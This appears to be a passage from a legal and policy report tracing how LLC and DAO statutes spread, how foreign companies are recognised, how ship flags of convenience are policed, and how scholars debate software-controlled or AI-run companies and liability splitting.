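The IRS controlled the main benefit of the LLC, and states had little reason to copy Wyoming's statute until that benefit was secure. This differs from the coercion that Shipan and Volden measured in their study of smoking laws, because the IRS did not order any state to adopt LLCs or threaten those that refused. A state that creates a company form for blockchain organisations or AI agents today can likewise give the entity legal existence but cannot decide how the federal government will tax or regulate it.

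The states' decisions also influenced the IRS. In December 1994, when 47 states had LLC statutes, the IRS relaxed its requirements for LLCs. Two years later it abandoned the four-feature test for domestic businesses and began taxing LLCs as partnerships by default unless their shares were publicly traded. Every state already had an LLC statute by then, so this later change cannot explain the statutes' spread.

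### Why the LLC was easy to copy

The LLC combined the limited liability of a corporation with the taxation of a partnership, both of which lawyers already understood. A legislature could adopt it without spending much money or taking away anyone's permits or property. Lawyers and accountants in every state had clients who wanted it, and there was no organised opposition. A few critics warned that LLCs would reduce federal corporate tax revenue. Hamill thinks the loss was small, because businesses could already get nearly the same result from a limited partnership with a corporation as the liable partner.

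Legislators also had help. From 1990, two committees of the American Bar Association collected information for state drafters and lobbied the IRS to relax its rules. IRS lawyers encouraged drafters to call them for advice before a state passed a statute that might fail the tax test. In *Some Musings as LLCs Approach the Fifty-Year Milestone*, Hamill, one of those lawyers, recalls advising state legislative committees.

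Model statutes probably contributed less to the LLC's spread than their prominence suggests. A working group of ten volunteers spent two years writing a prototype act. According to the American Bar Association's *Revised Prototype Limited Liability Company Act* (2011), it appeared in November 1992, and a separate uniform act followed in 1994. Eighteen states had passed LLC statutes by the time the prototype was published, although drafts of it had circulated earlier, and 36 had done so before 1994 began. Hawaii enacted the uniform act in 1996, but it was one of the last states to adopt the LLC.

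By then the number of earlier adopters had itself become an argument for passing an LLC statute. Alaska, which had turned the idea down twice, passed one in June 1994. A document in the Alaska Legislature's file on the bill noted that 34 states already permitted LLCs and that most of the others would probably follow. This is good evidence of diffusion, but it does not show whether legislators were imitating other states or trying to stop local businesses from registering elsewhere. The two motives are hard to separate because few legislatures left detailed records of their deliberations on LLCs.

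Wyoming could not keep the advantage of passing the statute first because it was so easy to copy. Delaware adopted the form in July 1992, fifteen years after Wyoming, and already had the courts, lawyers and reputation to attract businesses from other states. In fiscal year 2025, Delaware collected $522 million in annual taxes from LLCs and partnerships. Hamilton Brothers benefited even less than Wyoming, because the market for large independent oil ventures had collapsed by 1988 and the company's advisers never had the chance to use the form they had invented.

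## Statutes for blockchain organisations

Wyoming, which enacted the first LLC statute in 1977, passed a law for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) in 2021. A DAO is a group of people who pool money and make decisions through software on a blockchain, a public ledger stored on many computers. The programs, called smart contracts, hold the group's rules and carry out its payments. People join by acquiring governance tokens, which let them vote on matters such as how to spend the treasury. In July 2022 the law firm Kramer Levin cited an estimate of nearly 5,000 active DAOs with combined treasuries of $9.7 billion.

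Most decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) had no legal form. Their software worked without one, but a DAO that was not a legal person could not easily sign a contract, open a bank account or file a tax return. Its members also had no protection if somebody sued.

### Liability without a legal form

When two or more people carry on a business for profit together without forming a company, American law usually treats them as a general partnership, and each partner is personally liable for all its debts. California's statute applies "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership", and a partnership there can be written, oral or implied, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's commentary *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). Someone who bought a few tokens and voted once could therefore, in principle, be liable for all of a DAO's debts.

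In August 2021 the founders of bZeroX, which ran a crypto trading platform, transferred control of the platform to what became the Ooki DAO, allegedly believing that a DAO would put it beyond regulators' reach. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO the next year for offering leveraged trades without being registered or checking customers' identities. The DAO had no office or directors to receive court papers, so the court let the CFTC serve them by posting in the DAO's online forum. Nobody defended the case. Matsumura and Hopkins, in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, point out that anyone who did would have risked personal liability.

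On 8 June 2023 Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the DAO by default. He held in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the removal of its website. The decision is a fairly weak precedent, although the CFTC called it "precedent-setting", according to Baker McKenzie (2023). The judge had to take the CFTC's factual allegations as true, but four outside groups did file briefs disputing how he should classify a DAO.

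The Ooki DAO thus became a legal person for the purpose of owing a penalty, but its members had none of the protections that a registered company provides. Although the penalty fell on the DAO itself, private claimants have also pursued token holders. In March 2023 another federal court in California considered a claim by people who had lost $1.7 million in a phishing attack on the Ooki DAO's predecessor. They accused the DAO of negligence, and the court found it plausible that every token holder was a partner, because all of them allegedly had a right to share in the profits.

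The Lido DAO case involved much richer defendants. Lido runs a staking service, which locks up customers' cryptocurrency to help operate the Ethereum blockchain and keeps a percentage of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido tokens on an exchange, lost money, and sued the DAO and several investment firms for selling unregistered securities. The company Dolphin CL argued in court that Lido was autonomous software, not an entity anyone could sue.

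On 18 November 2024 the court rejected that argument. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the court held that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership that included Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. It dismissed a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint said too little about the firm's involvement. The ruling only let the case continue, so Samuels still had to prove his allegations.

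Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, a16z crypto, responded by warning that even posting in a forum might make a DAO member liable. That was an exaggeration, since the court had relied on allegations that the investors took an active role in management or intended to. ForkLog quotes him as concluding "It's time to DUNA", referring to a legal form that Wyoming had created for DAOs earlier that year. His firm was already a defendant in the Lido case when it supported the law that created the form.

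### Six statutes

By then, legislatures had been offering DAOs a legal form for six years. The main statutes differ in how much they let software do and in whom they make identifiable:

| Form | Can software manage it? | What it must disclose | Who answers for its debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont blockchain-based LLC, 2018 | Blockchain technology can provide all or part of its governance | Its purpose, technology, voting rules and security procedures, in its operating agreement | The company |
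| Wyoming DAO LLC, 2021 | Alone at first, but since 2022 only together with members | Identifiers of its smart contracts, and how far software manages it | The company |
| Tennessee decentralised organisation, 2022 | Yes | Identifiers of its smart contracts | The company |
| Marshall Islands DAO LLC, 2022 | Yes, if a human being keeps control | Identifiers of its smart contracts, and the identity of its main owners | The company |
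| Utah limited liability DAO, 2023 | No, members manage it under by-laws | A public blockchain address and a person responsible for forming it | The organisation, and sometimes members who vote against paying |
| Wyoming nonprofit association (DUNA), 2024 | Smart contracts can hold the rules and run votes | No registration | The association |

Vermont's statute barely departs from ordinary LLC law and does not mention DAOs. Any company that uses blockchain technology for a material part of its business can opt into it. Wyoming's statute was the first to name DAOs. Its original version was more radical, letting founders choose between a "member managed" and an "algorithmically managed" company. In an algorithmically managed company, the law gave management to the smart contract.

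In March 2022, Wyoming removed the option of having smart contracts alone manage a company. The law now gives management to the members, or to the members and any smart contracts together. National Law Review's *With New DAO Law on the Books, Utah Joins Race* (2023) explains the problem that management by code alone might have caused. If owners abuse a company, a court can sometimes disregard its separate personality and make them pay. If the only manager is code, a court looking for the wrongdoer might find nobody who could pay. Wyoming's statute also requires smart contracts to be modifiable and a company to dissolve if no natural person controls it any longer.

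Tennessee passed a statute in April 2022. It dropped the word "autonomous" but let organisations choose between members and software as managers, a choice Wyoming had abolished the month before. It is the most permissive of the American statutes on this point, because it has no equivalent of Wyoming's rule about a natural person in control. It does require that smart contracts can be changed, so presumably someone must be able to change them.

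The copying from Wyoming is unusually well documented. In September 2022 a Wyoming legislative committee considered a bill defining the "publicly available identifier" that every DAO LLC must file. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2022), a staff lawyer told the committee that the wording came from Tennessee, which had taken its own DAO language from Wyoming. The deputy secretary of state preferred the Tennessee version, and the committee agreed to sponsor the bill.

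The Marshall Islands, a Pacific republic of a few tens of thousands of people, also used Wyoming's text. Its *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* (2022) requires DAOs to include a warning about members' rights that matches Wyoming's almost word for word. It also keeps the "algorithmically managed" option, which Wyoming had dropped eight months earlier. Either the drafters preferred the older wording or they hadn't noticed the change. Drafters who were learning from Wyoming's experience would probably have adopted the correction too, or at least explained why they had not.

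The Marshall Islands did change other parts of Wyoming's law. In Wyoming, a smart contract generally overrides the company's articles where the two conflict, while in the Marshall Islands the written documents override the smart contract. The Marshall Islands also requires everyone with at least 25% of the ownership or votes to give the registrar their name, date of birth, address, passport number and crypto wallet addresses. If nobody holds that much, the people in effective control must provide these details. The registrar can dissolve a DAO that no human controls, so software may run the company day to day, but a person must be able to step in.

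The Marshall Islands had a more direct financial interest than Wyoming. A for-profit DAO pays tax there on its gross revenue even if it does no business in the country. The Act also names one private company, MIDAO Directory Services, as the registered agent that every DAO must use to receive legal papers.

Utah's legislators adapted a model law rather than Wyoming's text. The model law came from the Coalition of Automated Legal Applications (COALA), a group that wanted uniform treatment of DAOs. Utah's statute took effect in January 2024 and makes a DAO a legal entity in its own right instead of a kind of LLC. Members manage the DAO under by-laws, and it needs a human representative for tasks that software cannot do, such as signing a lease.

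Utah's most original rule applies when a DAO refuses to pay a judgment. A court can order a company's directors to pay, but a DAO may be able to spend its funds only if token holders vote to do so. Under the rule, members who vote against paying can become personally liable in proportion to their share of the votes. Other members risk only what they have committed to the DAO. This gives members a reason to vote for payment, but a claimant would still have to find out who controls each anonymous wallet.

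New Hampshire's legislature considered a bill inspired by the same model law in 2023. *Comparison of Utah, New Hampshire, and Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Legislation* (Nord, 2023) describes the bill as creating a new kind of entity regulated mainly through public transparency. That May, the bill was still in committee, where legislators wanted to work out how DAOs would register, settle disputes, dissolve and pay tax. Utah's and New Hampshire's texts are similar because both draw on COALA's model law, so the similarity alone is poor evidence that one state influenced the other.

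### Wyoming's second attempt

In March 2024 Wyoming created the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. The bill passed the state senate by 23 votes to 7 and the house by 50 to 10, according to CoinGeek. Fortune (2024) described the law, which a16z crypto supported, as the latest in a series meant to attract blockchain firms to the state.

A DUNA needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It is a legal entity separate from its members, so they are not partners and do not owe its debts. It comes into existence without registering with the state, so it has no articles to amend when its software changes and no list of owners to file. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, a DUNA whose membership falls below 100 automatically becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association unless its own rules provide otherwise (LegiList, *Unincorporated nonprofit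 associations-amendments*, 2026).

A DUNA is a nonprofit, but it can make money and need not be a charity. It cannot pay dividends or share profits with its members. According to PolicyRisk, it can pay reasonable compensation for work and, if its rules allow, buy back membership interests. These limits are much easier for a DAO that maintains free software to accept than for an investment club.

Wyoming's original 2021 statute treated software as a possible manager of a company, whereas the later DUNA treats a DAO as a large association of people who happen to use software for their rules and votes.

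### How many organisations use the statutes

Kramer Levin surveyed state registries in July 2022 and found fewer than five registrations in Tennessee. Wyoming had more than the other states, but none of the best-known DAOs had registered there. The survey could not establish how many of the registered companies were active DAOs, since a founder can register an LLC online without any members or software.

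Wyoming had 357 active DAO LLCs on 15 September 2022 and 472 in May 2025, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025). That is a net increase of 32% in two years and eight months, or fewer than four companies a month. In *Starting a DAO in the USA?*, the lawyer Teague reported nearly 400 search results for Wyoming DAO LLCs in May 2022, slightly more than the official count that September, probably because the search also returned inactive companies.

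At most about 7% of the estimated 5,000 DAOs were registered in Wyoming in 2022. The true share was almost certainly lower, because that figure counts every registration as a working DAO.

The number of DUNAs is unknown because they don't have to register. Two prominent DAOs have publicly adopted the form. One is Nouns DAO, which auctions a piece of digital art every day and gives each buyer one vote on how to spend the proceeds. Nouns DAO told Wyoming's legislators in its *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association* (2025) that it had adopted the form in 2024, after a vote of its members, without altering its smart contracts.

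The other is Uniswap, whose software runs one of the largest decentralised crypto exchanges. Its token holders approved a proposal by the Uniswap Foundation to turn the exchange's governance system into a DUNA called DUNI. The foundation had spent two years looking at legal structures. It wanted an entity that could sign contracts, hire service providers, deal with taxes and protect voters from personal liability.

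Uniswap is by far the more important of the two for judging the statutes, because it could afford good legal advice and had many alternatives. No DAO of similar size is known to have become a Wyoming DAO LLC.

### Why legislatures moved faster than DAOs

A legislature gives up little by passing a DAO statute. The statute takes nothing away from existing businesses and usually requires only a new form and a change to the registry's software, and the state gets publicity in return. Kramer Levin wrote that Vermont, Wyoming and Tennessee were competing to become the "Delaware of DAOs", and *National Law Review* described the states as "jockeying for position as crypto hubs". Both descriptions come from outside lawyers, but Wyoming's legislators also talk about the state's lead in digital assets as something to defend.

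Fees alone would not justify the effort. If 472 companies each pay Wyoming's minimum annual fee of $60, the state collects about $28,000 a year, a tiny fraction of what Delaware earns from LLCs. Wyoming must be hoping that DAO founders will bring jobs and other business to the state, or that one of the new forms will eventually become popular.

Private firms also had reasons to promote the laws. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in DAOs and could face claims as a partner in them. David Kerr helped write Wyoming's DUNA statute, and his firm, Cowrie, now administers Uniswap's DUNA. In the Marshall Islands, MIDAO has a statutory monopoly as registered agent. These interests help explain why statutes could appear before many DAOs had asked for them. They do not make a law bad, and the first LLC statute also served a private client.

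The DAOs had several reasons to hesitate. American CryptoFed DAO was one of the first to register in Wyoming. Soon afterwards, in November 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began proceedings to stop it from registering two tokens. The SEC alleged that the filing lacked audited accounts and made inconsistent statements about whether the tokens were securities. That question is a matter of federal law, so Wyoming's recognition of the DAO as a company did not affect it.

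The case probably discouraged other founders, but it is not strong evidence against the Wyoming form, because the SEC's complaints were about the filing and could have been made about a Delaware corporation. Still, the uncertainty has lasted a long time. In American CryptoFed DAO's *Regulatory Clarity for Intrastate Token Issuance by Wyoming DAOs and DUNAs* (2026), the company was still asking legislators for clearer rules on issuing tokens within the state.

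Partnership taxation, which first made the LLC attractive, was another deterrent for DAOs. An LLC taxed as a partnership must give each member a tax form showing their share of the income, so it must know who its members are. A DAO whose tokens change hands every few minutes between anonymous wallets cannot easily comply.

The special statutes also required more disclosure than ordinary LLC law. A Wyoming DAO must identify its smart contracts when it registers and amend its articles whenever those contracts change. Teague objected that many DAOs start as loose groups on social media and choose their software later. Wyoming and Tennessee required a DAO to dissolve if it went a year without approving a proposal or taking any action, which could have ended a DAO that existed only to respond to emergencies. Tennessee also set a default quorum of a majority of voting interests, although few token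 holders normally vote.

Wyoming's registry reported a rise in DAO dissolutions at the end of 2024, which an official attributed to uncertainty over the Corporate Transparency Act, a federal law that required most small companies to report their owners. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. By May, DAO registrations in Wyoming were rising again, which supports the official's explanation.

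Finally, DAOs could already get most of what they needed elsewhere. Some formed an ordinary LLC, and others used a Cayman Islands foundation, which can hold assets and sign contracts without shareholders and pays no local income tax. Lawyers and banks were used to these foundations. Teague concluded in 2022 that the American DAO statutes offered "a less-optimal LLC format" and that it was unclear why anyone would choose one.

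The DUNA removes some of these burdens, but an unregistered entity has trouble proving that it exists. Nouns DAO told legislators that Mercury, a financial technology company, had refused it an account because the company could not verify the DAO's status. An opponent in court could also argue that a DUNA had never properly formed, and members might have to litigate an expensive factual dispute before their limited liability protected them. Nouns DAO asked for an optional register. The Wyoming Legislature (2026) passed an amending act the next year, but the act's title, which lists its contents, does not include a register.

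Nouns DAO also asked for a clause expressly allowing AI agents to help run a DUNA, as long as human members could override them. It had recently launched an experimental agent to assist with its governance. The title of the 2026 act does not mention AI either.

### A slow start or a dead end

Supporters of the DAO statutes can point out that the LLC also started slowly. Wyoming's DAO LLC had more than four times as many registrations after four years as the LLC had after eleven years. This comparison is skewed in the DAO LLC's favour, because registering a company online is cheap and Wyoming's figures do not show how many of these companies hold assets or do any business.

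Nearly every state waited for federal tax approval before copying the LLC. Tennessee, the Marshall Islands and Utah, however, all passed DAO statutes within two years of Wyoming, when hardly any DAOs were using the form and federal regulators had not endorsed it. The spread of DAO statutes is therefore much weaker evidence of demand than the spread of LLC statutes after 1988.

The 1988 tax ruling raised demand for the LLC because the form had a clear advantage over its alternatives. The DAO LLC has no comparable advantage over an ordinary LLC. If federal regulators began treating DAO tokens generously, a DAO could benefit just as well through an ordinary LLC or a foundation. The LLC-based statutes are probably a dead end for large DAOs, although small groups may go on using them.

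The DUNA has better prospects because, unlike an LLC, it suits a large, changing and partly anonymous membership. Federal law might also come to favour it. Uniswap Foundation's *DUNI* says the form was designed to comply with federal legislation on crypto markets, including the CLARITY Act. If federal law treated DAOs without central control more favourably, and regulators accepted that a DUNA had no central control, the effect might resemble that of the 1988 tax ruling. But the DUNA has only two prominent adopters, and both chose it after its authors and backers had been actively promoting it.

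Researchers would learn more from how many DAO LLCs own something and file annual reports for several years, or how many large DAOs replace a Cayman foundation with a DUNA, than from more registrations in Wyoming, which would not settle the matter. They could count some of these changes from the DAOs' public votes, even without a state register. Further statutes would be good evidence only if legislators could name DAOs that had asked for them.

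DAOs would learn the most from a court ruling. The main purpose of all these forms is to prevent claims against investors as partners, which a judge allowed in the Lido case. If a court outside Wyoming dismissed such a claim because the DAO was a DUNA, lawyers would have a concrete reason to recommend the form. If the court let the claim go ahead, few DAOs would have much reason to adopt it.

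## Recognition abroad and regulatory arbitrage

Wyoming can shield the members of a blockchain organisation from its debts in Wyoming courts, but many lawsuits will start elsewhere. The shield works in California or Germany only if judges there accept that the organisation exists as a separate legal person, which is called recognition. Courts usually recognise companies formed in other jurisdictions, because trade would be difficult if a company had to form again everywhere it had customers.

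### Foreign companies in the United States

The internal affairs rule, which lets an Ohio manufacturer adopt Delaware's company law, also prevents conflicts between states. If every state where a company did business could set its directors' duties, the directors might be unable to fulfill all of those duties.

American states call a company "foreign" if it was formed in another state or another country. A foreign company that wants to do business in a state normally registers there, names a local agent to receive court papers and pays a fee. According to *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018), the fee is roughly what the state charges to form a new company. Illinois law forbids officials to refuse a foreign corporation on the ground that its home state has different rules on organisation and internal affairs.

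A few states are less accommodating. California applies some of its own rules, such as those on electing directors, to "pseudo-foreign" corporations, which are formed elsewhere but operate mainly in California. New York holds the directors of foreign corporations to some of its own liability rules. Even these states accept that the corporation exists, and only the state where it was formed can dissolve it.

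### *Centros* and *Überseering*

Several European countries used to apply a much stricter "real seat" rule, which required a company to be formed in the country from which its managers ran it. A company that broke the rule might lose its limited liability or its right to go to court. Two rulings by the European Court of Justice largely ended this practice for companies formed in other EU countries.

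*Centros* (1999) concerned a Danish couple who had registered a company in England, where £1 of capital was enough, while Denmark required 200,000 kroner. The company had never traded in England, and the Danish registry refused to let it open a branch in Denmark because the couple were evading the Danish minimum.

The court ruled against Denmark, holding that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse of freedom of establishment, the EU right to set up a business in another member state. Denmark argued that its minimum capital requirement protected creditors. But the registry would have accepted the branch if Centros had also traded in England, even though that would not have protected creditors in Denmark. Those creditors could also see that they were dealing with an English company.

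*Überseering* (2002) concerned a Dutch company that sued a German building contractor. Two Germans had bought all the company's shares, and the German courts found that its centre of administration had moved to Düsseldorf. Because it had not reincorporated under German law, it had no legal capacity in Germany and could not sue there. Baelz and Baldwin (2002) explain in *The End of the Real Seat Theory (Sitztheorie)* that the European Court of Justice held that denying legal capacity to a company validly formed in another member state was incompatible with freedom of establishment. A third ruling, *Inspire Art* (2003), ruled out a milder response. According to ECGI's *Centros and European Company Law*, member states may not impose special disclosure duties or special liability on such companies.

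Founders in other countries then formed English companies in large numbers, but the practice lasted only a few years. No European government tried to attract incorporations the way Delaware does. Several relaxed the requirements that had been driving founders to England, so the rulings led to changes in company law that no legislature had originally chosen.

The rulings protect only companies from the European Economic Area and from countries with a suitable treaty. LoPucki thinks a 1954 treaty probably gives Delaware companies similar rights in Germany. English companies lost their protection when the United Kingdom left the EU.

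The rulings could also matter for AI. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes a pilot under development that would use EU limited companies for autonomous AI systems. If one member state's law allowed such a company, the others would find it hard to refuse it a branch merely because their own law did not allow such companies.

### What recognition leaves out

Recognition means that a company exists and can act, but it does not permit the company to do any particular kind of business. The host jurisdiction also keeps several other means of control.

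Courts can refuse to apply a foreign rule that offends the basic principles of their own legal system, but this public policy exception is narrow. In *Centros*, the court let member states act against fraud and restrict companies for pressing reasons of public interest, but required that restrictions not discriminate or go further than necessary. A judge who wanted to refuse recognition to an AI-run company would probably have to explain why the company's legal form, rather than its conduct, was intolerable. The American state laws that deny personhood to AI raise a separate question about companies formed elsewhere.

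Licensing is a more reliable control. A foreign company needs the host country's permission to run a bank or a hospital, however the company was formed. The host country also decides how to tax it and can prosecute it under its own criminal law. The Ooki DAO, which had no legal form, still owed a penalty under American derivatives law.

Banks must also check who their customers are. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman asked 54 firms that sell ready-made companies to supply one without certified proof of identity. Seventeen agreed, but only two of them would add an anonymous bank account. The sample was small and the results date from 2011, but they suggest that an anonymous founder would have found it harder to open a bank account than to form a company. Similarly, a financial technology company refused the Nouns DAO an account even though Wyoming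 law recognised the DAO as a legal entity.

### Arbitrage and ordinary choice of law

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a jurisdiction's legal form to avoid rules that apply where one does business. It often disadvantages people who never agreed to the choice, such as a pedestrian hit by a company's delivery robot. In an ordinary choice of law, such as two firms agreeing to settle disputes under English law, each party can read the contract, ask for a better price or refuse to sign.

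The same registration can involve both ordinary choice and arbitrage. If a Californian start-up registers in Delaware because its investors know Delaware law, it is making an ordinary choice, since the investors have agreed to it. The founders are engaging in arbitrage if they choose Delaware to hide their identities from Californian creditors. Defenders of charter competition usually have the investors in mind. LoPucki objects that company law also affects outsiders, for instance by determining whether an injured person can recover money from a company's owners.

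Arbitrage can be legal. The founders of Centros openly avoided the Danish capital rule, and the court allowed it. Arbitrage can also be harmless, because the rule a founder avoids may be a bad one. The Danish minimum did little for creditors, since a company could spend the money the day after it registered.

### Flags of convenience

This kind of arbitrage has its longest history in shipping. A ship has the nationality of the country where its owner registers it, and that country's law governs much of what happens on board, including safety standards and the crew's working conditions. Many countries register only ships with some local connection, but others run open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions. Critics call their flags "flags of convenience" because owners can use them to avoid taxes, labour rules or safety requirements at home.

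Many ships are now registered outside their owners' home countries. According to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets at the start of 2026, while the largest registers were those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) gives Liberia 17.4% of the world's tonnage, Panama 15.2% and the Marshall Islands 12.5%, or 45.1% together. With Singapore and Hong Kong, the top five registers hold 58%.

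Countries that received these ships could inspect them in port, though they could not change Liberian law. The Paris MoU, an agreement among European and Canadian maritime authorities, has coordinated these inspections since 1982. Inspectors check the ship as well as its certificates, and can detain it until the owner repairs any serious faults. A ship with repeated detentions may lose access to every port in the region. The Paris MoU (2026) reports that 4.18% of inspections in 2025 led to a detention and that authorities banned 19 ships.

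The authorities also place each flag on a white, grey or black list according to its ships' inspections and detentions over three years, and they inspect ships from black-listed flags more often. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts ten flags on the black list, all with much smaller registers than the three leaders. Inspectors detained ships flying Cameroon's flag in 44 of 138 inspections and ships flying Tanzania's in 59 of 205.

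The biggest open registers now compete partly on their safety records, because a detention costs a shipowner money. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas each had at most one negative mark on 19 measures. The International Chamber of Shipping, which publishes the table, represents shipowners, and it rates Panama rather generously. Lloyd's List reported that Panama was still on the Paris grey list, although it had been removing "shadow fleet" ships, which carry oil in defiance of sanctions.

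Inspections gave registers a reason to maintain standards without requiring any international agreement on who may register a ship, but they did not end the arbitrage. Owners still choose flags for lower taxes and cheaper crews, and the worst ships can avoid strict ports. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that fraudulent registration has become enough of a problem that the International Maritime Organization is working on guidelines for registers.

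The Marshall Islands, which has the third-largest ship register, also sells registrations to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A port inspector can board a tanker registered there, but a DAO may have no physical presence anywhere. The closest equivalents to a port are the banks, payment processors, data centres and other businesses that a software-run company needs. A government can set conditions for these businesses regardless of where the company is registered.

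### Companies with no members

No AI system has legal personhood yet, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software can get most of the practical benefits of personhood without a new legal grant. An ordinary American LLC would be the legal person, and its operating agreement, the private contract that sets its internal rules, would require it to do whatever the software decided.

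*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) starts with a rule in the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states have adopted. Under the rule, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. A family company might briefly have no members if the surviving parent died before the children joined. The Act also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, but the 90-day rule is not among them, so Bayern concludes that a founder could remove the time limit.

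Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company could then own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer, although no human within the company would have authority over it. Bayern adds that only one state's courts would need to allow this, because other states would almost certainly recognise the company under the internal affairs rule.

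The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he argued that a company without members is no longer an LLC. More generally, he thought courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working provisions, and that New York's own provisions let an LLC survive for a time without members. Virginia even allows founders to form one without members and sets no default time limit. Even if a court ordered dissolution, this would only begin the winding up of the company, which can take years.

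Bayern also asks what a court would gain by intervening late. Suppose a memberless company buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover eight months later that software runs the company. The seller has no obvious right to get the house back, and the neighbours have suffered no legal wrong.

No court appears to have ruled on the question. Scherer reasonably argues that a provision for a short gap does not show that legislators wanted companies to have no members indefinitely, and a judge could easily agree. But Bayern has alternatives. A founder could form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both, so each would still have a member. Or the operating agreement could require 990 of 1,000 scattered members to approve any change, with 20 of them paid to vote no.

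LoPucki, who finds Bayern's ideas alarming, doubts that the memberless version is legal but accepts that the pair of companies would work. He found that similar arrangements were possible in most of the eight foreign jurisdictions he examined. The United Kingdom and Switzerland prohibit circular ownership. Switzerland also requires human managers, but a human who only carried out the software's instructions could satisfy that requirement.

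The practical obstacle is finding a founder who wants to leave the LLC, because leaving means giving up the profits as well as control. Bayern points out that the founder would also remain liable for personal negligence, such as releasing dangerous software, because an LLC does not protect people from claims over their own wrongdoing. Anyone who mainly wanted to make money would stay on as a member, so the likely founders are philanthropists, hobbyists and people who want to conceal something.

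### Whether competition would protect them

Bayern has said that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked his technique. LoPucki argues that charter competition makes this almost impossible. If a state banned software-controlled companies, they would move their registrations elsewhere and the state would lose their fees. Each government therefore has a reason to allow these companies, even if all governments would be better off without them.

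Governments would also have trouble finding the companies they wanted to ban. LoPucki cites a study in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 providers in 181 countries. Almost half of the providers did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. He expects software-controlled companies to prosper first in crime, because courts cannot imprison software or deter it with the threat of punishment.

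This is a serious argument about incentives, but the record since 2018 does not support "impossible". Wyoming allowed smart contracts alone to manage a DAO LLC but ended this within a year, and the Marshall Islands requires a human to keep control. Both governments chose these restrictions even though they sell the registrations. LoPucki could answer that they restricted only a special form that few people use, and that Bayern's technique relies on ordinary LLCs.

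LoPucki considered a federal law requiring companies to disclose their owners very unlikely. Congress passed one in 2021, the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Treasury exempted American companies before the law had achieved much. A national government can overrule competition among its states, but in this case it did not keep the requirement in place for domestic companies.

The weakest part of LoPucki's argument is its focus on the place of registration. He accepts that a government can seize assets within its borders and set conditions for doing business there, but replies that governments have usually deferred to the law of the place where a company was formed. Governments treated ships the same way until port authorities decided to inspect them. An anonymous company that dealt only in cryptocurrency and rented servers abroad would be much harder to reach than a ship, but a company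 that wanted ordinary customers and a bank account would not be.

It is also unclear how much the legal form adds to the danger, because criminals already use anonymous companies under human control, and harmful software can operate without a company. LoPucki answers that a company gives software an identity it can use to sign contracts and build up wealth. That identity would help a fraudulent business that needed to look legitimate but would be of little use to a computer virus.

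### Splitting a business among thinly funded companies

A company whose human owners keep the profits while software runs it is a more likely problem than a company with no human owners. Chesterman warns that giving AI systems their own liability shield would worsen a moral hazard that company law already struggles with. *Personhood for AI Entities*, a November 2026 paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, analyses the hazard as an economic problem. Solum, who wrote an early article on legal personhood for AI, includes the paper's abstract in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) and strongly recommends the paper.

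Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when the people involved would still take enough care. An AI-run company costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many companies with very little money in each. Copies of a program can run any number of these companies, while a conventional firm would need extra managers and staff to divide itself this way.

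Suppose a business has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. If one company with $1 million in assets runs the whole business, it can pay only $1 million when the harm occurs. Its expected payment is therefore $10,000 a year, or 10% of the expected harm.

If the owner instead divides the same business and the same $1 million among twenty companies with $50,000 each, the overall risk is still 1%, but only one company is liable when the harm occurs. That company pays its $50,000 and fails, while the other nineteen keep their combined $950,000. The expected payment falls to $500 a year, or 0.5% of the expected harm.

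| Arrangement | Paid if the harm occurs | Expected payment per year | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with $1 million | $1 million | $10,000 | 10% |
| Twenty companies with $50,000 each | $50,000 | $500 | 0.5% |
| Twenty companies liable for one another's debts | $1 million | $10,000 | 10% |
| Twenty companies, each with $10 million of insurance | $10 million | $100,000 | 100% |

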